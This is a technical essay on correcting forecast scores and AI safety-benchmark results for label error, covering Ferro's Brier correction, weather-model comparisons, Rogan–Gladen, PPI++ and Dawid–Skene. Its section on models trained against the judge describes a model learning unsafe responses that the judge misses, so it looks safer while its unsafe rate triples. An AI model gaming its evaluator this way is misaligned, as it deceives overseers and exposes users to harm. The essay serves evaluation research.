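In *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert matched 74 pilots' icing reports with data from specially equipped research aircraft. The research data showed icing in 43 of the 53 cases where the pilot had reported it, and in 17 of the 21 where the pilot hadn't. Both shares are 81%, so in this sample a pilot's report was almost useless for telling whether there was ice. The researchers add that their method can't account for tornadoes that nobody saw, because those never enter the records.

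### Deriving the corrected Brier score

Ferro starts by requiring that the corrected score, averaged over the errors observers might make, equal the Brier score against the truth. This must hold whatever the true outcome is.

Let S1 be the corrected score when the observers record the event, and S0 the score when they don't. If the event happened, they record it with probability 1 − r1, so the requirement is

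(1 − r1) × S1 + r1 × S0 = (1 − f)²

If it didn't happen, they record it with probability r0, so

r0 × S1 + (1 − r0) × S0 = f²

These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

S1 = [(1 − r0)(1 − f)² − r1 × f²] / (1 − r0 − r1)

S0 = [(1 − r1)f² − r0 × (1 − f)²] / (1 − r0 − r1)

Take a forecast of 0.3 and the hail observers' error rates. The ordinary Brier score is 0.49 if they record hail and 0.09 if they don't. The corrected scores are

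S1 = (0.98 × 0.49 − 0.10 × 0.09) / 0.88 = 0.535

S0 = (0.90 × 0.09 − 0.02 × 0.49) / 0.88 = 0.081

If hail really fell, the average corrected score is 0.9 × 0.535 + 0.1 × 0.081 = 0.49. If it didn't, the average is 0.02 × 0.535 + 0.98 × 0.081 = 0.09. Both equal the score against the truth. S1 has to be higher than 0.49 because observers miss the hail on a tenth of hail days, and the forecaster's score on those days is only 0.081.

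The evaluator doesn't need to know how common hail is, because the corrected scores have the right average on hail days and on other days separately. The forecaster who says 1% now has an expected score of 0.0099, and the one who says 2.88% has 0.0103, so the honest forecast gets the better score. In the earlier tornado example, the corrected scores are 0.25 for the forecaster who says 50% and 0.29 for the one who says 30%, before and after the observers improve. The correction therefore fixes both problems that Ferro identified.

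A forecast of 0% on a day without recorded hail gets a corrected score of −0.02, which is better than perfect, so only averages of corrected scores are meaningful. The correction also makes the scores noisier. The gap between the 1% and 2.88% forecasters would typically reach the usual 95% threshold for significance after about 430 days with true outcomes, but takes about 1,570 days with corrected scores.

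### Correcting the score or the forecast

Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, suggest that it may be better to adapt the forecast to the noisy observations, as the perturbed-ensemble method does, than to change the score. They examined a 2012 proposal to replace each observation with a distribution of likely values, and proved that the resulting score isn't proper, because the best forecast under it contains the observation error twice. The observational-probability method has the same fault.

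For yes-or-no events, adapting the forecast and correcting the score are closely related. Adapting a forecast f means replacing it with the probability that the event will be recorded, r0 + f(1 − r0 − r1), and then using the ordinary Brier score. If the error rates stay the same, the difference between two forecasters' adapted scores on any day is the difference between their corrected scores multiplied by (1 − r0 − r1)², which is 0.77 for the hail observers. Both methods therefore give the same winner with the same confidence.

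However, only the corrected score is suitable for tracking progress while the observations change. Brehmer and Gneiting connect the choice of score to the more basic question of whether a forecaster should predict the true value or the observed value.

### The correction for temperatures

A similar correction works for quantities such as temperature. A common score for a forecast with mean m and spread s, leaving out a constant, is

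log s + (y − m)² / (2s²)

where y is the reading and lower is better. The first term penalises a wide forecast and the second penalises a reading far from the mean. As in the earlier temperature example, independent observation errors with a standard deviation of ω add ω² to the average of (y − m)². The version of Ferro's score given by Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, subtracts it again:

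log s + [(y − m)² − ω²] / (2s²)

This correction applies Bowler's subtraction within a score for the whole forecast. The ideal ensemble from earlier has a spread and a true error of 1.0 K, and the observation error is also 1.0 K. Lower scores are better. The uncorrected score averages 1.00 for the correct spread and 0.85 for a spread of 1.41 K, so the forecast that is too uncertain scores better. The corrected averages are 0.50 and 0.60, so the correct spread scores better.

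### What the correction requires

Ferro's correction requires accurate error rates, particularly for rare events. If the evaluator of the hail forecasts assumed an r0 of 1.5% instead of 2%, a forecast of 1.56% would get the best corrected score. If the evaluator assumed 2.5%, a forecast of 0.43% would. An error of half a percentage point in r0 can therefore favour a forecast that is wrong by about half.

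The correction also requires label errors to be independent of the forecast, given the true outcome. For example, on days without hail, observers must be as likely to record hail by mistake when the forecast was 40% as when it was 0%. This assumption usually fails when the event is defined by crossing a threshold, such as a temperature record. Days that come close to the record are hard to forecast, and a small error in the reading is enough to change their label.

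The correction can then do more harm than good. Suppose there are 1,000 days without a record high. On 900 of them the weather was far too cold for one, the forecast was 0%, and the observations are correct. On the other 100 the temperature came close, the forecast was 40%, and the thermometer wrongly showed a record on 20 of them. The overall false-alarm rate r0 is therefore 2%, and we assume r1 is 0. The Brier score averages 0.016 against the truth and 0.020 against the uncorrected observations. The corrected score averages 0.001, because it allows for false alarms on the 900 cold days, when there were none.

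### Error rates that depend on the forecast

Ramon, Lledó and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in the observational reference*, studied how errors in the reference affect the measured skill of seasonal forecasts. Their extension of Ferro's score lets r0 and r1 vary with the forecast probability. The corrected score becomes

(f − y)² + r(f) × (2f − 1)(1 − 2y) / (1 − r0(f) − r1(f))

where y is the recorded outcome and r(f) is r1(f) if y is 1 and r0(f) if y is 0. In the example of 1,000 days, r0 is 0 for forecasts of 0% and 20% for forecasts of 40%, and the corrected average is 0.016, as it should be.

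To estimate the rates, the evaluator needs a second dataset to treat as the truth. One recent study sorted the forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. For each bin and month, the researchers counted how often the reference recorded an event absent from the second dataset, and how often it missed an event that the second dataset contained.

The extended score is no longer proper, because forecasters can change the size of the correction by changing their forecasts. Suppose r1 is 0 and the evaluator's table gives an r0 of 40% for forecasts between 30% and 40%, and of 20% for forecasts between 40% and 50%. Suppose also that on some days the true chance of an event is 40%, and that observers record a false event on 20% of such days without one. An honest forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.24. Lowering the forecast to 39% brings a larger correction and improves the expected score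 to 0.20. This matters little if forecasters made their forecasts without seeing the table. It would be a serious weakness in a competition, or if developers trained a model on the score.

Both versions also divide by 1 − r0 − r1, so they become unstable when that number is small. Suppose r0 is 5% and r1 is 90%, which makes the divisor 0.05. A forecast of 0.3 then scores 7.69 if the observers record the event and −0.31 if they don't, although its Brier score against the truth would be 0.49 or 0.09. If r1 were 91%, the 7.69 would become 9.59. When the divisor is below 0.05, the usual advice is to treat the corrected score only as a diagnostic. For the pilots' icing reports, r0 was 10/14 and r1 was 17/60, so the divisor was only about 0.002.

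### Averaging over the possible truths

Ferro's method averages over the records that observers might produce for a given truth. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, instead average over the possible truths for a given record. With hail on 1% of days, recorded hail is real 31% of the time. A forecast of 0.3 on a day with recorded hail therefore scores 0.31 × 0.49 + 0.69 × 0.09, or about 0.215. When observers record no hail, there is still a 0.1% chance that it fell, so the score is 0.090.

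The table compares the methods for a forecast of 30% every day. It is a bad forecast, but the differences are easy to see:

| Score | Hail recorded | No hail recorded | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score against the truth | | | 0.094 | 0.040 |
| Uncorrected Brier score | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.067 |
| Ferro's correction | 0.535 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.076 |
| Bessac and Naveau's correction | 0.215 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.021 |

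Both corrections have the right average, but Bessac and Naveau's is much less noisy. Naveau and Bessac proved in a 2018 paper that its variance is never higher than Ferro's.

The disadvantage is that the evaluator needs a prior, here the 1% chance of hail before anyone looks at the records. If hail fell on 2% of days and the evaluator still assumed 1%, a forecast of 1.27% would get the best score, whereas under Ferro's correction the true 2% would. The prior must also suit each day. For yes-or-no events, this score differs from the observational-probability method only by a term that the forecast can't change, so in the tornado example, a prior of 5% for every day would again put the worse forecaster ahead.

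For temperature or wind, the method moves each reading towards the long-term average before scoring. Bessac and Naveau tried it on a month of hourly wind speeds from a station in Wisconsin, where, under their assumptions, the reading has a weight of 86% and the average 14%. The corrected scores varied less than the uncorrected ones, and their average was closer to the ideal score. But the ideal score came from an assumed distribution of the true wind, which nobody had observed, so the agreement is only weak support for the method.

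The simulations are more informative because the truth was known. They tested whether a score could distinguish imperfect forecasts from a perfect one, using 1,000 noisy observations at a time. As the noise grew, the uncorrected score increasingly led to rejecting the perfect forecast. The corrected score did about as well as scoring against the truth. However, the simulations gave the method the correct prior, which an evaluator rarely has.

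### Record heat in two datasets

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, an October 2026 paper co-written by Ferro, is the study that sorted forecasts into ten bins. It compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on land temperatures in 2022. A record is a temperature above the highest value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour, according to the ERA5 reanalysis.

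ERA5 and the study's other reference, HRES-fc0, often differ on whether a record occurred. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. If ERA5 is treated as the truth, HRES-fc0 misses 49% of the records, and 60% of the records it contains are false. Yet r0 would be only about 0.2%, because almost none of the study's roughly 257 million combinations of place and time are records.

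HRES-fc0 and ERA5 differ partly because of resolution. HRES-fc0 has a 9 km grid and ERA5 a 31 km grid, so HRES-fc0 contains detail in mountains and along coasts that ERA5 smooths away. HRES-fc0 is also cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics.

These differences changed which forecasts looked better. The table covers extreme heat three days ahead, and the third and fourth rows use the score with forecast-dependent error rates:

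| Reference | Dataset treated as the truth | Better forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| HRES-fc0 | HRES-fc0 | AI models |
| ERA5 | ERA5 | About equal at moderate thresholds, ECMWF's ensemble at the highest |
| HRES-fc0, corrected | ERA5 | AI models |
| ERA5, corrected | HRES-fc0 | AI models |
| 5,778 weather stations | The stations | AI models |

Against HRES-fc0, WeatherNext 2's Brier scores for records were 24% better than those of ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherGen's were 21% better. Both models had been trained on HRES-fc0. Against ERA5, they scored worse than the ensemble, mostly because they gave higher probabilities to records that exist only in HRES-fc0. An older AI model, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, beat the ensemble against ERA5 but came last against HRES-fc0. A forecast scores better when its errors resemble those of the reference, just as a reward model scores better when it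 repeats wrong labels.

The researchers conclude from the corrected scores that the AI models' advantage holds whichever dataset is the truth, but the agreement between those scores is weaker evidence than it seems. If ERA5 is the truth, correcting the scores against HRES-fc0 should reproduce the scores against ERA5, which the researchers also calculated directly. However, at the highest thresholds, ECMWF's ensemble leads in the direct scores and the AI models lead in the corrected ones, so the correction seems to have failed there.

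The bins may explain why, because records are so rare that most forecasts must fall in the lowest bin. There, the correction applies the same error rates to a forecast of 0% on a plain and one of 9% on a mountain ridge. But the datasets disagree far more in the mountains, and the AI models give higher probabilities where only HRES-fc0 has a record. The label errors therefore still depend on the forecast within the bin, as in the example of 1,000 days. The researchers mark the thresholds at which the divisor falls below 0.05, beyond which the corrected score is only a diagnostic.

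The comparison with weather stations is more convincing because it doesn't require choosing between ERA5 and HRES-fc0. The AI models weren't trained directly on the station readings, and the researchers defined records from each station's own history. WeatherNext 2's scores for records were 10% better than ECMWF's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's were 7% and 16% better. However, the stations aren't fully independent, because ERA5 and HRES-fc0 both use their readings, and the test covers only one year and one variable.

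### The same forecasts with a different winner

A second study from October 2026 changed the reference and nothing else. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, took forecasts for 2020 from HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, and from three AI models that each give a single value instead of an ensemble. They selected the heat records in ERA5 and measured the typical error of the two-day forecasts for those cases against each dataset:

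| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 K | 0.87 K |
| GraphCast | 1.42 K | 1.40 K |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 K | 1.42 K |
| FuXi | 1.42 K | 1.49 K |

HRES has the largest error when scored against ERA5 and the smallest when scored against HRES-fc0, even though the forecasts and selected cases are the same. HRES starts each forecast from HRES-fc0, so its errors probably resemble those in HRES-fc0.

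A small shift in the reference value can change which model scores better. If one model forecasts 40 °C and another 41 °C, a reference value of 40.2 °C favours the first and one of 40.9 °C favours the second. The reversal also appeared when the researchers selected only cases in which both HRES and the AI model had predicted a heat record, so it doesn't come from choosing cases by their outcome. For observed wind records, however, HRES had the smallest errors regardless of which dataset the researchers used to identify the records and which they used to measure the errors.

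The researchers also tested two-day temperature forecasts for 2022 from four AI ensembles, scoring the whole forecast distribution. Measured against ERA5, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble. Against HRES-fc0, three scored 43% to 61% worse than ECMWF's, while WeatherNext 2, the only one fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, scored 31% better. The researchers caution that the models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the training data caused the difference.

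Van Velthoven and colleagues didn't correct their scores for observation error. They showed how far the rankings depend on the reference, but not which ranking is right. Errors that ERA5 and HRES-fc0 share would not show up in the comparison. ERA5 also supplied the record thresholds throughout, which may favour models trained on it. In 2022, ERA5 has only 28 heat cases more than two standard deviations beyond the old record, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave.

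They recommend stating, for any test on weather records, which dataset was used to define the old record, which to select the events and which to measure the errors. They also suggest using station measurements as a separate check.

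## Correcting safety-benchmark results for label error

A gold subset is a small sample of responses from a safety test that experts label with extra care. An evaluator can use it to estimate the judge's error rates and then correct the score on the full test. It is the nearest equivalent in safety testing to checking forecasts against weather stations.

### Estimating the error rates

The evaluator estimates r0 from the gold responses that the experts call safe and r1 from those they call unsafe. Unsafe responses are hard to collect from a model that rarely fails. If the true unsafe rate is 1%, a random sample of 500 contains only about 5. But r1 matters little when failures are rare, so the experts should spend most of their time on safe responses. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each kind first, then using a formula to divide the remaining effort. For a judge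 with an r0 of 2% and an r1 of 10% that flags 2.88% of responses, the formula recommends about 15 safe responses for every unsafe one. The best ratio would be about 46 to 1, but the formula uses the measured rate in place of the true rate of 1%.

Evaluators without gold labels can estimate the error rate by labeling each response more than once. If two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate e, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of responses, so 18% disagreement implies an error rate of 10%. This method underestimates the error rate of a judge that repeats its mistakes. If an LLM judge's verdicts differ on 1% of responses between two runs, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.5%, even if the judge is wrong on 12%.

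Meteorologists use triple collocation when they have three different data sources. Stoffelen introduced it in 1998 to estimate the errors in ocean winds from buoys, a satellite and a weather model. It uses the same reasoning as the earlier calculation with three temperature datasets, so the sources' errors must be independent.

Dawid and Skene had solved a similar problem for labels in 1979. In a simplified version of their model, each judge is right equally often on safe and unsafe responses, and c is twice its accuracy minus 1. If A12 is the share of responses on which judges 1 and 2 agree, then

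2 × A12 − 1 = c1 × c2

and the three pairs together give

c1² = (2 × A12 − 1)(2 × A13 − 1) / (2 × A23 − 1)

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of responses, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Let c1 be twice judge 1's accuracy minus 1. Then c1² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64. If the judges do better than chance, c1 is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which uses no true labels, gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

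The full Dawid–Skene model gives each judge its own r0 and r1. A program first treats the majority verdict as the truth and estimates each judge's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each response is unsafe, re-estimates the rates from these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. If three judges each have an r0 of 2% and an r1 of 10%, and the true unsafe rate is 1%, a response flagged by exactly two judges has a 68% chance of being unsafe.

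Both methods fail when sources share errors, because a shared error looks the same as agreement on the truth. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time, and two LLM judges are each right 80% of the time and make identical mistakes. The judges agree with each other on every response and with the expert on 77% of them. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for both judges and 77% for the expert.

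Real judges aren't identical, but those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were often nearly unanimous and wrong. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to the verdicts of 38 judges on JudgeBench. The model was right on 70.9% of the pairs, barely better than a majority vote (70.4%). Its log loss, a proper score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 1.68, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every pair a probability of 50%. Counting shared errors as independent evidence would produce this kind of overconfidence.

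Stoffelen's sources measured or calculated the wind in physically different ways, which makes shared errors less likely. An evaluator might combine labels from an expert, an LLM judge and an automatic check, such as running a model's code. Using three LLM judges trained on similar text would protect much less against shared errors.

### Recovering the true rate

With r0 and r1 in hand, the evaluator can rearrange the formula for the measured rate q to get the true rate p:

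p = (q − r0) / (1 − r0 − r1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. A measured rate of 2.88% becomes (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88, or 1%. For the safer model in the earlier example, 2.44% becomes 0.5%, which restores the twofold difference that the judge's errors had obscured.

The corrected rate is less precise than the measured one. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, which in the notation used here is

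[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² r0(1 − r0)/m0 + p² r1(1 − r1)/m1] / (1 − r0 − r1)²

where n is the number of responses in the test, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses in the gold subset. With 10,000 test responses, the first term alone gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. If r0 comes from 500 safe responses, its uncertainty alone gives 0.7 points. Estimating r1 from 50 unsafe responses contributes only 0.05.

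The combined standard error is 0.73 points, so the 95% interval around the 1% estimate runs from below zero to about 2.4%. The correction has removed the bias, but the interval is too wide to distinguish this model from one that never fails. Experts would have to label about 6,900 safe responses for r0 to contribute no more uncertainty than the 10,000 test responses do.

Comparing two models is easier if they have the same r0, because it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one measured rate from the other. Dividing the measured gap of 0.44 points by 0.88 gives a corrected gap of 0.5 points. With 10,000 responses per model, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 0.26 points, even if the evaluator knows r0 only roughly.

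Sometimes the judge makes the estimate worse. If the evaluator ignored the judge and had experts label 500 random responses, the standard error would be 0.44 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a better estimate than using the same number of expert labels directly. If r0 and r1 are equal, both must be below about 15% in the best case, where half of the responses fail, and below about 1% when 1% fail. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' responses. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test of general-purpose responses.

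Experts could instead read every flagged response. Of the 288 flagged responses in the example, they would confirm 90 as unsafe, which shows that at least 0.9% of the 10,000 responses are unsafe. They would then have 212 of their 500 labels left for the unflagged responses. If they found nothing unsafe among those 212, up to 1.4% of the unflagged responses could still be unsafe. Reading every flagged response is therefore a good way to prove that a model gives unsafe responses, but not that it rarely does.

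### The inversion behind three corrections

The Rogan–Gladen formula, Ferro's corrected Brier score and a correction used in training are all the same calculation. Let v1 be the value an item would receive if its true label were 1, and v0 the value if it were 0. The corrected value is

[(1 − r0) × v1 − r1 × v0] / (1 − r0 − r1) if the recorded label is 1

[(1 − r1) × v0 − r0 × v1] / (1 − r0 − r1) if the recorded label is 0

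Averaged over the judge's possible errors, this equals v1 for a true 1 and v0 for a true 0. Only the values differ between the three corrections:

| Correction | v1 | v0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen's rate (1978) | 1 | 0 |
| Natarajan and colleagues' training loss (2013) | Loss if the true label is 1 | Loss if the true label is 0 |
| Ferro's Brier score for a forecast f (2017) | (1 − f)² | f² |

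With v1 = 1 and v0 = 0, each flagged response in the example counts as 1.1136 unsafe responses and each unflagged one as −0.0227. The total is 288 × 1.1136 − 9,712 × 0.0227, or 100 unsafe responses in 10,000.

Natarajan and colleagues devised a corrected loss for training classifiers on mislabelled data. It has the same expected value as the loss against true labels, so a program can minimise it without the true labels. With more than two categories, the evaluator tabulates how often each true category receives each label and inverts the table as a matrix.

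No published evaluation of a language model seems to use Ferro's score, so applying it to safety filters that output probabilities is a proposal. But it requires no assumptions about the labels beyond those of the Rogan–Gladen formula. All three corrections assume that label error rates depend only on the true label, and they become unstable as 1 − r0 − r1 approaches zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

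Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, calculates the judge's rate minus the experts' rate on a random gold subset, then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on the full test. This correction doesn't require estimates of r0 and r1.

Suppose experts call 5 of 500 gold responses unsafe (1.0%), and the judge flags 15 of them (3.0%). The judge's rate is 2.0 points too high, so its 2.88% on the full test becomes 0.88%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

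estimate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the test − judge's rate on the gold subset)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge. The evaluator chooses the λ that minimises the variance. Here that λ is about 0.3, so the estimate is 1.0% + 0.3 × (2.88% − 3.0%), or 0.96%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods mathematically. For yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ and maximum likelihood are both as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Maximum likelihood finds the values of p, r0 and r1 that best explain all the labels together. The original PPI method is less precise, and the Rogan–Gladen formula is the least precise of the four.

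The standard errors below come from their formulas, for 10,000 test responses, 500 random gold responses, and a judge with an r0 of 2% and an r1 of 10%. The figures for the 1% rate are approximate because the gold subset would contain only about five unsafe responses.

| Method | True unsafe rate 1% | True unsafe rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 0.44 points | 1.79 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.75 points | 1.04 points |
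| Original prediction-powered inference | 0.66 points | 0.94 points |
| PPI++ or maximum likelihood | 0.38 points | 0.90 points |

Combining 500 expert labels with the judge's verdicts is as informative as having about 2,000 expert labels when 20% of responses are unsafe, but only about 680 when 1% are. The gain is smaller at the lower rate because most of the judge's flags are false alarms.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also tried the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models on 414 to 494 votes per pair. Two LLM judges predicted every vote, and the researchers used a random tenth of the human votes as the gold subset, repeating this 1,000 times. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is most of the possible range. A standard calculation using only the 41 to 49 human votes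 gives a narrower interval, about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges' predictions seem to have added nothing useful. The judges' shrinkage factors, 1 − r0 − r1, were only 0.14 to 0.46.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the gold subset isn't a random sample. Suppose the experts collect 250 safe and 250 unsafe responses to get a good estimate of r1. The judge flags 5 of the safe ones and 225 of the unsafe ones, so its flag rate in the subset is 4 percentage points too low. The original prediction-powered method would add those 4 points to 2.88%, giving about 6.9%, while Rogan–Gladen would still recover 1%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. Weighting the gold responses can correct prediction-powered inference, but the evaluator must know how likely each response was to enter the subset.

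For a single new model, a random gold subset with PPI++ is usually the better choice. But if error rates are stable across models, an evaluator could pool 6,900 safe gold responses from several of them. The Rogan–Gladen estimate for each new model would then have a standard error of about 0.27 points and need no new expert labels.

### Testing whether a model is safe enough

A release decision may depend on whether a model's unsafe rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test assumes the unsafe rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the measured rate is too low for that assumption to be plausible.

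The test converts the limit into the rate the judge would measure at that limit, which is 2.88% for a 1% limit. It then subtracts a safety margin for sampling error in the test responses and uncertainty in r0 and r1. With 10,000 test responses, 500 safe gold responses and 50 unsafe ones, the margin for 95% confidence is about 1.06 points. The model therefore passes only if its measured rate is below 1.82%, but even a perfectly safe model would score 2% on average.

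Experts working alone would do better here. They could label 500 random responses and certify the model if at most one was unsafe. This test would wrongly certify a model at the 1% limit about 4% of the time. It would pass a model with a true rate of 0.1% about 91% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the judge-based test. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps. For example, if the true rate is 0.5%, the limit is 1% and r1 is 10%, the judge helps only if r0 is below about 0.2%.

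The experiments used more common failures. One simulation set the failure limit at 25% and used 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Other experiments tested small toxic-comment classifiers, and the chatbot Alpaca-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels. The tests wrongly certified models about 5% of the time or less, as intended. The judge-based test was better than expert labels alone at recognising safe models when the judge was accurate, but tests built on prediction-powered inference were usually better still. None matched an ideal test given the exact values of r0 and r1.

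The main advantage of modelling the judge explicitly is that an evaluator can see whether false alarms or misses are the problem. Feng and colleagues call the 5% limit guaranteed, but their proof allows the error to exceed it by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. They also warn that the approximation may be poor for rare failures, where accuracy matters most in a release test.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

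With few gold labels, maximum likelihood can give implausible values of r0 and r1. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts both to ranges that the gold subset supports. If the judge flagged 10 of 495 safe gold responses, the paper's default 75% range for r0 is about 1.5% to 3.0%. The program then searches for the best-fitting values of p, r0 and r1 within those limits.

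The restriction makes the estimates steadier but can bias them if the true error rate is outside the range. In experiments on toxic comments and SafeRLHF, the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the methods that treat all responses alike, roughly the improvement expected from 10% more gold labels. A second version groups responses by the judge's confidence and gives each group its own error rates. It lowered the squared error by up to about 30%, and helped most when gold labels were scarce.

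Shen and colleagues also found that if the evaluator fixes r0 and r1 at slightly wrong values, the estimate stays biased however many responses the judge labels. At a true unsafe rate of 1%, an error in r0 shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in r1. Their theory doesn't cover the version they tested, which uses the same gold labels to set the ranges and to fit the rates. The method modestly improves on PPI++ when the gold subset is small, but it doesn't change how much the estimate of a rare failure rate depends on r0.

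### Using every available judge

Li instead considers how to combine many judges' verdicts into a probability for each item. Li argues for keeping all the judges if gold labels show how far to trust each one, whereas evaluators often keep only the most accurate. A judge that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the evaluator can reverse its verdicts. In theory, an extra judge can't worsen the best possible forecast, since the forecaster can ignore it.

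Li tested this on JudgeBench, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and LLMBar, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Li used half of the items to weight the judges and recalibrate the combined probability, and the other half to test it. Before recalibration, the five best judges were more accurate than the full panel on JudgeBench (79.3% against 73.9%). After recalibration, the full panel had the lower log loss on all four benchmarks, for example 0.006 against 0.013 on RewardBench 2.

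These results look too good. A log loss of 0.006 corresponds to a typical probability of 99.4% for the recorded answer. Recalibrating a simple majority vote raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%, although recalibration only converts each vote share into a probability and adds no information about the responses. The most likely explanation is that the preferred response almost always had the same code in the data, so the program could learn to give that answer regardless of the votes. Land and Bikel's audit is another reason for doubt. It flagged 8.7% of the JudgeBench items it examined as probably mislabelled or subjective, so 100% accuracy would mean repeating the benchmark's mistakes.

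The argument that weak judges can help is still sound, but the experiments provide little evidence of how much they help. In practice, the program must also learn each judge's weight from limited gold labels, and judges from the same company may add little new information.

### Error rates that differ between models

A judge's r0 and r1 can change with the model being judged, whereas a thermometer's reading doesn't depend on which forecast it will be compared with. In the earlier example, the judge's r0 was 2.5% for the safer model and 2% for the other, and the safer model's measured rate was 2.94%. Correcting that rate with the other model's r0 gives 1.07%, so the safer model still looks worse.

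The correction can make a wrong comparison worse. In Fiedler's biology test, both judges wrongly put Gemma about 12 points behind Qwen. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other. The formula divides by the shrinkage factor, so a small factor magnifies the effect of any mismatch in the error rates.

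The best remedy is to collect separate gold labels for each model. With separate error rates, Rogan–Gladen no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but one of its intervals ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate gold labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points. The true gap was 4.8 points, and three of the four PPI++ intervals missed it. On the mathematics questions, all four PPI++ intervals contained the true gap of 0.3 points. Fiedler shows that PPI++ would become the Rogan–Gladen formula if an evaluator used one model's gold labels for both models and adjusted λ to remove the bias.

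Checking whether the judge has the same error rates on two models also takes many labels. With 500 safe gold responses from each model, the estimated difference in r0 has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Detecting a real difference of half a point would take roughly 7,000 from each. Fiedler therefore considers a small measured difference necessary but not sufficient for sharing gold labels between models, and recommends publishing the judge's error rates and shrinkage factor for every model, with confidence intervals. When the shrinkage factor is low, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

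In a safety test, the closest equivalent to Ramon and colleagues' forecast-dependent error rates is to estimate separate error rates for each model, and within each model for groups such as long and short responses. Each extra group needs its own gold labels.

### Models trained against the judge

If developers use a judge's verdicts as a training reward, the model may become safer, or it may learn to produce unsafe responses that the judge misses. Such training raises r1, so error rates measured beforehand no longer apply.

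Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 1% before training, and the judge flags 2% of safe responses as unsafe (r0) and misses 10% of unsafe ones (r1). Training raises the true rate to 3% but also raises r1 to 80%. The measured rate falls from 2.88% to 2.54%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 0.6%, so the model appears safer even though its true unsafe rate has tripled.

Similarly, WeatherNext 2 scored better against the dataset it had been trained on than against ERA5. But weather models can't change the temperature, and station readings can expose their errors. In a safety test, the evaluator needs new expert labels for a sample of the trained model's responses, including ones the judge passed. In this example, 500 random responses would contain about 15 unsafe ones, 12 of which the judge had missed. If the true rate of unsafe responses were 0.1%, a sample of that size would probably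 contain none.

Having a second judge that isn't used in training also helps, as long as it doesn't share the first judge's errors. If the developer repeatedly picks the model version that the second judge prefers, that judge becomes part of the training process too.

### A gold subset with errors of its own

Experts also make mistakes, and even a few matter when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose experts wrongly call 0.5% of safe responses unsafe and miss 5% of unsafe ones. Among 10,000 responses, of which 1% are truly unsafe, they label about 50 safe responses and 95 unsafe ones as unsafe. Their measured rate is 1.45%, and both prediction-powered inference and Rogan–Gladen will reproduce that rate instead of the true 1%.

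The experts' mistakes also distort the judge's apparent error rates. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts', it flags only about 1 of the 50 responses that the experts wrongly call unsafe. It therefore seems to miss 40% of unsafe responses, although its true miss rate, r1, is 10%. Mistakes that the judge and the experts share make its error rates look too low, as they did for judge K.

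A second group of experts can review every gold response on which the judge and the first experts disagree. They should also review a random sample of the rest, because checking only the disagreements would miss mistakes that the judge and the first experts share. Feng and colleagues suggest that future methods might treat the human label as another imperfect measurement of the truth, as the Dawid–Skene model does, but this would bring back the assumption that errors are independent.

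Alternatively, the evaluator can define the target as the share of responses that a named panel would call unsafe under a written policy. The panel's verdict is then correct by definition, so only the judge's errors need correcting. Another evaluator can check the result, though it doesn't measure how many responses would hurt someone.

### Responses with no single truth

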